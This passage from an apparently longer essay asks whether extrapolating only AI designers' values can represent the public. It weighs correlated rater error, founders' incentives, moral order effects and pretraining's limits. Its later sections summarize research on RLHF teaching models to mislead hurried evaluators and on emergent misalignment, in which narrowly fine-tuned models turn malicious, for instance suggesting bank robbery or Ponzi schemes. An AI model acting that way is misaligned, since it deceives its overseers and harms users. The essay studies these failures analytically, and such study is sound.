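The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. If any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n people is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people.

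| Correlation ρ | 5 people count as | 40 people count as | 4,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 28.8 | 97.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, hiring 4,000 raters instead of 40 raises the effective number of independent raters from about 8 to about 10, and hiring more could not raise it above 10. Hiring from different workplaces helps more. If the 4,000 raters worked in 20 workplaces of 200 people each, and errors were correlated only within a workplace, they would count as about 191 independent raters. These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

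Correlation also reduces the advantage of forty raters over five designers. Suppose s is one person's typical distance from the population average. If errors are independent, the average of forty people is typically about 0.16s from the population average, and the average of five is about 0.45s away. At ρ = 0.1, these distances rise to 0.35s and 0.53s. Both groups are then poor guides to the public, and a larger group from the same workplace would do little better.

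Drawing raters from more workplaces does not reduce a bias they all share. If strain adds three percentage points to the comforting answer in every workplace, the combined result is also three points too high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that this average shift would be the same even if raters' errors were uncorrelated.

### What designers have in place of an hourly wage

Designers may have far more money at stake than raters do. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public showed that each of its seven founders held about 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make each founder's shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

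The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive but does not remove it, because a founder with $40 billion would still keep $8 billion. It also gives them an unselfish reason to want a high share price, which would mean more money for causes they care about.

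Anthropic also designed its voting rules to protect the founders from investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* explains that the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, regardless of how many shares they own. They could therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety without losing control. A separate trust elects most of the board, and its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

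The blogger thezvi is less reassured in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic warned that its founders' interests may differ from those of investors, and that an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could insure against. Other people would bear much of that loss, whereas the founders would share in the gains from success. But a large enough catastrophe would hurt the founders too, so they have some reason to be careful.

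Loyalty can make designers' errors more alike. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and that some of them met more than ten years ago. Anthropic described its culture in the filing as "low-ego" and "truth-seeking". Such a culture may help colleagues correct each other, but people who have debated together for a decade have heard many of the same arguments. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, averaging the seven founders' judgments would reduce error only about as much as averaging those of 2.5 independent people.

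Departures can narrow the range of opinion further. If people who disagree with a company's leaders tend to resign or lose their jobs, those who remain will agree more than the original group did, and some of them may keep their doubts quiet. Extrapolation could in principle recover those unspoken doubts, but not the opinions of people who had left, because they would no longer be in the extrapolation base.

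### Who becomes a designer

People also choose an employer partly because of what they already believe. For example, someone who thinks humanity should hand many of its decisions to a superintelligence may be more willing than others to help build one. A belief like this would matter a great deal in designer-only extrapolation because it concerns how much people should leave to the AI.

Surveys show that experts and the public differ about AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. It also found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. The two groups agreed on some questions. For example, just over half of each wanted more control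 over how AI is used in their own lives.

Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. If 17% of the public is optimistic and optimists are about six times as likely as other people to enter the field, 55% of entrants will be optimists, even if nobody changes their mind. But experts may also be optimistic because they know more about AI, in which case the public would become more optimistic if it learned the same facts. Working in the field might also make people optimistic because their income and reputation depend on it. Pew's figures are consistent with all three explanations. Its experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so they may differ from the few people who would design a superintelligence.

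### Whether extrapolation would remove these incentives

If a designer owns shares in her company and believes its next model is safe to release partly because she would profit, extrapolation should correct her. The AI could show her simulated self the evidence about the model, which does not depend on the share price. If she also wishes that money did not affect her judgment, the condition "were more the people we wished we were" would count against the belief.

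Errors that people make only to earn a reward should be even easier to remove. A rater who guesses the majority's answer for an extra eleven cents does not believe that answer, and an AI with an accurate model of the rater's mind would detect this. For these errors, defenders of extrapolation are right that rater training is a poor precedent.

Extrapolation would have more difficulty with values that a career has formed. After ten years at an AI company, the designer may sincerely care more about rapid progress than about the communities it disrupts. If told how she came to hold this value, she might reply that doctors also learn to care about patients by treating them, and nobody thinks less of their concern. Extrapolation starts from the person she is now, so it would keep the value if she still endorsed it. Programmers could instead ask what she would want if she had never worked in AI.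 But they would have to choose another life for her, and she might have learned different values as a nurse than as a banker.

Selection is a deeper problem because it can make a group unrepresentative without distorting anyone's judgment. If people who already wanted AI to make many of humanity's decisions were more likely to become designers, each of them might hold that view for reasons unrelated to money. Removing every incentive would then leave the group just as unrepresentative. A broader extrapolation base would reduce the imbalance directly. Defenders of a narrow base have to hope that people with different starting values would agree after reflection, and the absence of an hourly wage is no reason to expect that.

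## Whether longer reflection removes individual error

Designers may not face the pressures of paid rating. They also differ from raters in how long they are supposed to think, since a rater may spend only a minute or two on a judgment, while extrapolation aims at what a person would conclude after years of thought. If raters err mainly because they are hasty, and long thought corrects such errors, then the effects of small rater pools are weak evidence about designers. There is good evidence that raters' judgments are often shallow, but much weaker evidence that reflection would correct them.

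### How shallow raters' judgments are

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports cases of raters contradicting themselves in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, they scored how harmful it would be to answer a request. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

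Most raters were more consistent than this. PluriHarms has three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Some raters may have noticed a real difference between the prompts.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This result comes only from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. To measure a person's inconsistency, the RLHF paper groups the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divides the variance of the person's scores within a theme by the variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random. It splits the raters at the median of this ratio,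 then repeatedly samples five raters and takes a majority vote on each prompt, with 50 as the cutoff for harmful.

The paper's appendix reports a smaller effect than the headline figure. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The headline figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 prompts are 18.7% of 150. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore appears to change about one label in nine, rather than nearly one in five. Labels also change easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests.

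The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency was not just noise. But the measure may count care as inconsistency. Someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question about self-harm from a dangerous one will have more varied scores within that theme, and so look less consistent, than someone who condemns every request that mentions self-harm.

Raters can also be shallow in the same way, which produces shared bias. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave raters written rules for identifying harmful conversations. The raters flagged death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, without working through the rules. Better training would probably reduce this error.

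Changing many labels may have little effect on a model. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabeled an existing safety dataset, 27.5% of the prompts moved from safe to harmful or the reverse. A classifier trained on the new labels scored 0.811 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the old labels. Many of the changed labels may have been on borderline prompts, where either label is defensible.

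### Time limits and missing information

An earlier experiment seemed to show that RLHF teaches models to exploit hurried evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems.

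Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model for the story questions never saw the stories, so it could not reward correct answers. The model being trained saw only the start of each story, which was not enough to answer about 88% of the questions. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and improved the instructions, accuracy rose during training to over 70%. They tested only one version of the task and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. The original researchers replied that they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

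Supplying the story corresponds to the "knew more" condition in extrapolation, and it probably helped a lot here. But we can learn little from the dispute about how further thought affects someone who already has the relevant facts. Moral questions are a better test, because people can know everything about a case and still disagree about what to do.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

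If careful thought removes accidental influences on moral judgment, professional philosophers should be less susceptible to them than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by presenting pairs of moral problems in different orders. In one problem, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone in front of the trolley.

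People were more likely to rate the two actions as equally good or bad if they read about pushing first. The proportion who did so rose from 54% to 73% among philosophers, from 55% to 71% among academics in other fields, and from 53% to 68% among people outside universities. The increase was largest, from 50% to 75%, among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, though the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

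The order in which people consider moral problems tends to shift their judgments in only one direction. According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), order affects judgments of an action only when people normally accept that action and have just considered one they reject. For example, people judge diverting a trolley with a switch more harshly after they condemn pushing a person into its path, but approving of the switch first does not make them more tolerant of pushing.

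In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to reflect carefully, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the problem, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley problem, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

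Among all participants who saw the pushing problem, 24% rated the two actions equally when the switch came first and 45% did when it came second. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect detectably reduced the effect of order, although reflection did change people's answers. Across both kinds of trolley problem, including one where the bystander drops the victim through a trapdoor, 39% of those who reflected rated the two actions equally, compared with 54% of the rest.

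The study also tested whether wording affects choices. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. One program will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In problems of this type, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved, though the programs were the same. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

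Participants then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split, so seeing both descriptions may have helped, even though being told to imagine different descriptions had not. An AI that extrapolated someone's volition could show the simulated person many descriptions of every choice, more than most people have the patience to work through.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five effects of wording and context in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* and found a possible advantage for philosophers. Laypeople, but not philosophers, were significantly more willing to divert a shark from five swimmers toward one fisherman when the question mentioned saving the five but not killing the fisherman. However, Wiegmann acknowledged that this result would not stay significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all five problems, the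 effects were smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so.

A minute or two of reflection is a poor substitute for the years that extrapolation would represent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman said they still expected order and wording to have little influence on people with enough expertise. But many of the philosophers they tested had already thought about these problems for years. About 40% said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the study, and order affected them no less than it did the others.

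### Studies in which reflection changed people's views

Discussion can change opinions substantially. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of people, give them briefing materials, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. One such poll, America in One Room, brought together more than 500 American voters for a weekend in 2019. The share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about four-fifths to about two-fifths, which brought them closer to Democrats.

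The organizers of such polls count an opinion as better when people hold it after hearing information and opposing arguments. They have no independent way to check whether it is correct. Everyone reads the same briefing and hears the same experts, so people may converge partly because the organizers chose what they would consider. Designers who all went through the same extrapolation procedure could converge for a similar reason.

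In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) looked for agreement behind political slogans. They recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when answering it. Someone who began with "abortion is murder", for example, had to explain what good thing that rule protected. GPT-4 then summarized each person's value on a card. The process typically took 15 minutes.

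GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one of these values to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle in which the arrows led back to their starting point. Afterward, 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair position in the graph, even if others had judged another value wiser.

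This is some evidence that people can recognize an improvement in values that they did not think of themselves. But the study counted a change as an improvement if participants approved of it, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. A better test would give some people a story in which a character moves from value A to value B, and others an equally persuasive story about the reverse change. If majorities approved of both changes, they would be responding to how the stories were told rather than to the values.

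A smaller study, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), tested whether reflection helps an AI predict individuals' judgments. Twenty-one people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a simulated orchard behaved respectfully. A chatbot guessed which features of the agent's behavior each person was using to decide and suggested others to consider. Each person then labeled 50 scenarios. A reward model based on the whole conversation predicted a person's labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a model built without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and reflection raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

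Blair and colleagues measured improvement by how well each person's judgments could be predicted, and prediction can improve even if the judgments are unwise or people disagree. Agreement among participants was 0.34 for the orchard and 0.46 for the car, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Everyone labeled the scenarios after the dialogue, so these figures do not show whether reflection had brought people closer together. The dialogue may also have influenced the labels. Several people revised their idea of respect because of a feature the chatbot had suggested, and the reward model also had access to that suggestion.

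### Objections to an ideal advisor

Philosophers were debating a version of extrapolation before anyone proposed it for AI. According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them. In Peter Railton's example from *Moral Realism* (1986), Lonnie is ill while traveling and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him.

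Lonnie lacks only one medical fact, but the theory is harder to apply when someone has to choose between whole lives. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that an advisor who had only read about a life would not fully know what it was like, and that an advisor who tried to live every possible life would face new difficulties. For example, a person who already knows city life cannot discover what it is like to live in a village and never have known anything else. The earlier life changes the experience of the later one, so the advisor's verdict may depend on which life came first.

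The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But Sobel doubted that such a person could judge reliably. Someone who remembered thousands of incompatible lives at once might be overwhelmed, and it is unclear which life's standards they should use to compare the rest. He also thought that an advisor with vastly greater abilities might see the actual person's life much as we might see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

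Defenders of extrapolation can answer part of this. An AI might estimate what each life is like without making one simulated person live them all, and it wouldn't have to give a person every fact if a few would settle the question. Under Yudkowsky's measure of distance, the AI should also be cautious when the extrapolated person has become too different for the actual one to understand. But someone would still have to decide which experiences matter and how to compare them, and two reasonable decisions might produce different advisors.

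Yudkowsky admitted that different starting definitions might settle at different endpoints, which raises the same problem. He expected each endpoint to be self-consistent, but this means only that a person or procedure that reached it would approve of staying there, and two people with opposite views can both meet that condition.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues against the view that people share a core of moral values beneath their disagreements. On its account, people act by recognizing what someone like them does in their situation. They learn these standards from other people's example, approval and punishment. The standards vary with the group and the setting, and so does the line between a serious moral rule and a mere custom. If this is right, reflection has no common core to uncover,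 which removes one reason to expect everyone to reach similar conclusions.

Almost every society condemns unprovoked killing within the group, which could be evidence of a shared core. But societies might have adopted the same rule because they faced the same problem, in which case they might not agree on new problems, such as how much to leave to a superintelligence. If Leibo and colleagues are right, extrapolating only the designers might mainly make their community's standards more consistent. Extrapolating everyone would represent more communities, but their wishes might have little in common, leaving Yudkowsky's AI little to act on.

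### Two people who weigh the same arguments

Two people with the same facts can reflect on the same arguments and reach different conclusions. In an invented example, Ann and Ben are helping to design a superintelligence, and they ask whether it should stop people from climbing a dangerous mountain. They agree about how many climbers die and how much the survivors value the experience. Both know the argument that people's lives are their own to risk, and the argument that a young climber who dies loses decades that an older self would have treasured.

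Let 0 represent an undecided view, positive numbers support for allowing the climb, and negative numbers support for stopping it. Suppose each argument moves a person 4 points toward its side if they are undecided or already lean that way, but only 2 points if they lean the other way.

| | Considers first | View | Considers second | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Freedom | +4 | Protection | +2 |
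| Ben | Protection | −4 | Freedom | −2 |

Ann would let people climb, and Ben would stop them. If they then consider nine more pairs of equally strong arguments, each in the same order as before, every pair moves each of them another 2 points in the direction they already lean, and they finish at +20 and −20. Neither has made a factual mistake or ignored an argument. It can even be sensible to give less weight to an argument that conflicts with one's other views, since a surprising conclusion often signals a hidden flaw. Both might therefore look back and approve of every step they took.

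The programmers could make order irrelevant by having the AI measure each argument's effect on an undecided person and add up the results. Ann and Ben would then both finish at 0. But this imposes a way of thinking that both of them might reject, and it isn't obvious that people should judge every argument as if they had heard no others.

The AI could also simulate each person considering the arguments in many orders. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a sample would be enough to show that the answers varied. The result would have high spread, in Yudkowsky's terms, and the AI should hesitate to act on it. If the AI tried only one order, it would find no spread and might act confidently on an answer that was an accident of that order.

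What the example implies for small groups depends on where the order of the arguments comes from. If the AI presents the arguments to everyone in the same order, all of humanity could reach Ann's conclusions, and a broader extrapolation base would not help. If the order comes from people's upbringing and education, a broad base would include many people like Ann and many like Ben, while five designers who had read the same books might all be like Ann. The experiments on philosophers resemble the AI-ordered case, since the researchers assigned the order at random. They are evidence that the outcome of reflection can depend on the order of the arguments, but not that this affects small groups more than large ones. How much the difference between Ann's and Ben's conclusions would matter depends on whether values are fragile.

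### What more thought can and cannot correct

Reflection should be most effective against noise. The PRISM rater who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would probably settle on a stable score after considering it many times. Suppose one judgment on a 100-point scale typically contains 20 points of noise, and people's lasting personal leanings typically put them 5 points from the population average. If these errors are independent, averaging reduces them as follows.

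| Judgments averaged | Typical noise left | Typical leaning left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, one judgment each | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 people, 16 judgments each | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 80 people, one judgment each | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Five designers who each considered a question 16 times would have no more noise than 80 raters who each considered it once. The defenders of extrapolation are right that more thought can make up for having fewer people in reducing noise, but it cannot reduce the error from leanings. Each designer brings the same leaning to all 16 judgments, so the group's average stays 2.2 points from the population's, four times the distance for 80 raters. Real people also remember their earlier answers, so thinking again would remove less noise than the table suggests.

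Reflection may not remove a person's leaning unless it rests on a false belief or a motive the person disowns. So far, the effects of order and wording on philosophers seem to be errors that reflection does not remove. Years of simulated reflection, with every problem described in many ways, might still remove them even though a minute of thought did not.

Reflection could also strengthen an error by giving it a justification. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch problem first, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen pushing first. The order of the cases had apparently affected whether philosophers accepted a general principle, as well as how they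 judged one case.

The 2015 study did not reproduce this result (the proportions were 59% and 62%), but it found a similar effect on another principle. Some philosophers had read about a bystander who pushes the victim, and others about one who pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor. Of those who had read the trapdoor version, 32% said it was morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22% of those who had read the push version. The difference among other academics was smaller and not statistically significant. Philosophers may be more inclined than other people to adjust their principles to fit their latest judgments.

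This habit usually makes a person's views more coherent, and extrapolation would encourage it. But once an accidental judgment has become a principle, the person may use it to overrule sound intuitions about other cases. If five designers discuss their principles together, one designer's accidental judgment could also persuade the other four. Their simulated selves would then agree on the mistake and have a reasoned defense of it.

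## Whether pretraining corrects a narrow group of raters

Reflection does not remove leanings that a small group's members share and would keep after reflecting. In today's language models, pretraining may provide a safeguard against such leanings. The base model learns from the writing of a very large number of people, including many kinds of people missing from the rater pool. Preference training then adjusts this model, and the KL penalty discourages large adjustments. If most of a model's behavior comes from pretraining, forty raters with unusual tastes may not change it much.

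If pretraining strongly corrects for a narrow group of raters, that would help explain why the effects of small rater pools look modest. Those effects would then be a poor guide to extrapolating values from designers alone, unless extrapolation had a safeguard of its own.

### A behavior that the base model almost never shows

Suppose people who are unhappy at work ask a base model for advice, and it recommends starting a company in 0.1% of its answers. The raters all work in technology and prefer this advice in 62% of comparisons, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.5. Suppose also that all answers of the same type get the same reward.

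Shapira and colleagues' formula includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the behavior's share of the base model's answers. This factor is 0.16 for a behavior that appears in 20% of answers but only about 0.001 here. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly vanishes when the base model is confident.

That conclusion depends on the optimization pressure. With constant rewards, the formula is equivalent to a sum of logarithms:

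log-odds after training = log-odds in the base model + β × reward gap

The base model contributes ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9, and the raters contribute 0.5β.

| β | From pretraining | From raters | Total | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 4 | −6.9 | +2 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 10 | −6.9 | +5 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 20 | −6.9 | +10 | +3.1 | 96% |

At β = 4 the safeguard works well, since fewer than one answer in a hundred recommends starting a company. At β = 10 it is failing, and at β = 20 it has almost no effect. The advice reaches half of all answers at a β of about 13.8, compared with about 2.8 for a behavior that began at 20%. So a behavior that is 200 times rarer in the base model needs only about five times the β to become as common. Best-of-N has the same weakness, since the chance that at least one sample recommends starting a company rises from 1.6%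 with 16 samples to 63% with 1,000.

The safeguard also protects only against behavior that is rare in the pretraining text. Many people have written in favor of letting AI make important decisions, so a base model would probably express that view fairly often, and raters who shared it would have little resistance to overcome. The resistance is also the same whether the raters are right or wrong. If nearly everyone who wrote about a subject was mistaken, a few well-informed raters would have to overcome the same −6.9 to teach the model the truth.

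*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that there is a fixed limit on how far supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can move the model's wording away from human language. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers has no such limit, because the reward does not depend on how the model reaches them. The proof is about language, not values, but it is a reason to doubt that a model will stay close to its pretraining unless something in later training keeps it there.

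### Strong students and weak teachers

In the sum of log-odds, pretraining counteracts the raters' influence. A more hopeful possibility is that a model could use what it learned in pretraining to infer what its raters were trying to reward and ignore their mistakes.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), researchers at OpenAI tested this by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger base model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success was

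performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and that copy. A student that gave the same answers as its supervisor would recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, including questions of ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap under the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. Students recovered the least when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, usually about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

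That last task is the closest to RLHF, and its result counts against the safeguard. The result is even less encouraging because the "correct" labels were human raters' own choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict those choices perfectly, including any bias the raters shared.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by adding a training term that rewarded the student for keeping its own predictions when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, typical recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term directly allows what the student learned in pretraining to override a narrow teacher's labels. But it also reinforces the student's own mistakes, so it helps only where pretraining has made the student's predictions more accurate than those labels.

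Whether a student model copies its supervisor's errors also depends on the kind of error. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes have no simple pattern for a large one to learn. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy, since future models will have learned a great deal about how people behave. A rater pool's leanings seem especially easy to copy, because a base model has read many descriptions of what young graduates or software engineers tend to think. "Answer as a software engineer would" may therefore be a simpler rule for it to learn than "answer correctly".

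Longer training also made copying worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also shows mathematically that the teacher's quality limits the student's accuracy, and that training must stop before the student fits the teacher's errors. As with β, the more closely developers fit a model to a narrow group, the less its pretraining protects it from that group's errors.

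By 2026 a weaker model could design a stronger model's training as well as label its data. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little alignment training. Its best method used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the model's initial score and a perfect one. The version Anthropic released after full training closed 72%. A weak supervisor can therefore move a strong model much closer to a target. But the researchers chose the ten faults and the scoring in advance, so the experiment could not have exposed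 a mistake in the target.

### When a model acquires its values

The safeguard assumes that preference training starts from something close to the base model. But developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers first, and *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that this stage had the largest effect on the opinions a model expressed.

They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, saved copies at intervals and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability was close to its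 peak after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

The models had learned the opinions in their training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, probably because the chatbot that wrote them often avoided taking sides, and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and didn't plan to teach them opinions about immigration.

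Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the model's values much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the further shifts as minimal, although supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style but expressed much the same values. So they generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When this data favored support for immigration, which the model already leaned toward, direct preference optimization raised support by 53 points. When the data favored opposition, the model moved only part of the way. Proximal policy optimization, a common method for the last step of RLHF, hardly moved the model in either direction, though the model moved further when the researchers weakened the penalty for change.

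These results confirm that preference training tends to keep a model near its starting point. They also show that this starting point may already be narrow, because the penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version, not the base model. In the career-advice example, suppose 5% of the fine-tuning answers recommend starting a company and the model learns to do the same. The contribution from earlier training is then −2.9 instead of −6.9, and the same raters at β = 4 raise the advice to 28% of answers instead of 0.7%. A few thousand fine-tuning examples from one source would therefore remove most of the protection pretraining gives, before any rater compares answers.

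Bhatia and colleagues used small models and did not study pretraining, so they cannot say how much of a model's outlook comes from pretraining. But they cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in the safety behavior of Google's Gemini models. If the pattern is general, the narrow group with the most influence is whoever wrote the example answers or built the model that wrote them, and researchers who look only at raters may miss that group.

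### Narrow training with broad effects

Pretraining can also spread an error. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published had found it highly unexpected.

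Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), using bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where a model receives only a score for each answer. Because a score carries so little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that training brought out something already in the model.

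The pretrained model probably already contained many characters. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model predicts text partly by inferring who wrote it. Given 143 words of a new article, the base version of Llama 3.1 correctly named the journalist. Later training teaches the model to play one helpful character most of the time, but it can still play the others.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how training on one narrow topic could change the character a model plays. Suppose the model's training so far implies a one-in-a-thousand chance that this character would deliberately harm people. Suppose also that a harmful answer about car repair is ten times as likely to come from such a character as from a careless but decent one. Training on three independent examples of such answers would raise the odds a thousandfold, to about even. The model would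 then be likely to give harmful answers about money and medicine too, because the people who wrote its pretraining text knew that someone who sabotages cars is likely to be dangerous in other ways. Shapira and colleagues' theorem applies to each prompt separately, so it cannot predict this spread.

Wang and colleagues found signs of such characters inside models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features associated with recognizable kinds of text. They identified ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment, and the strongest corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

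In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on text about villains therefore seems to enable a model to imitate one, but gives it little tendency to do so until later training presents the villain's words as the model's own answers.

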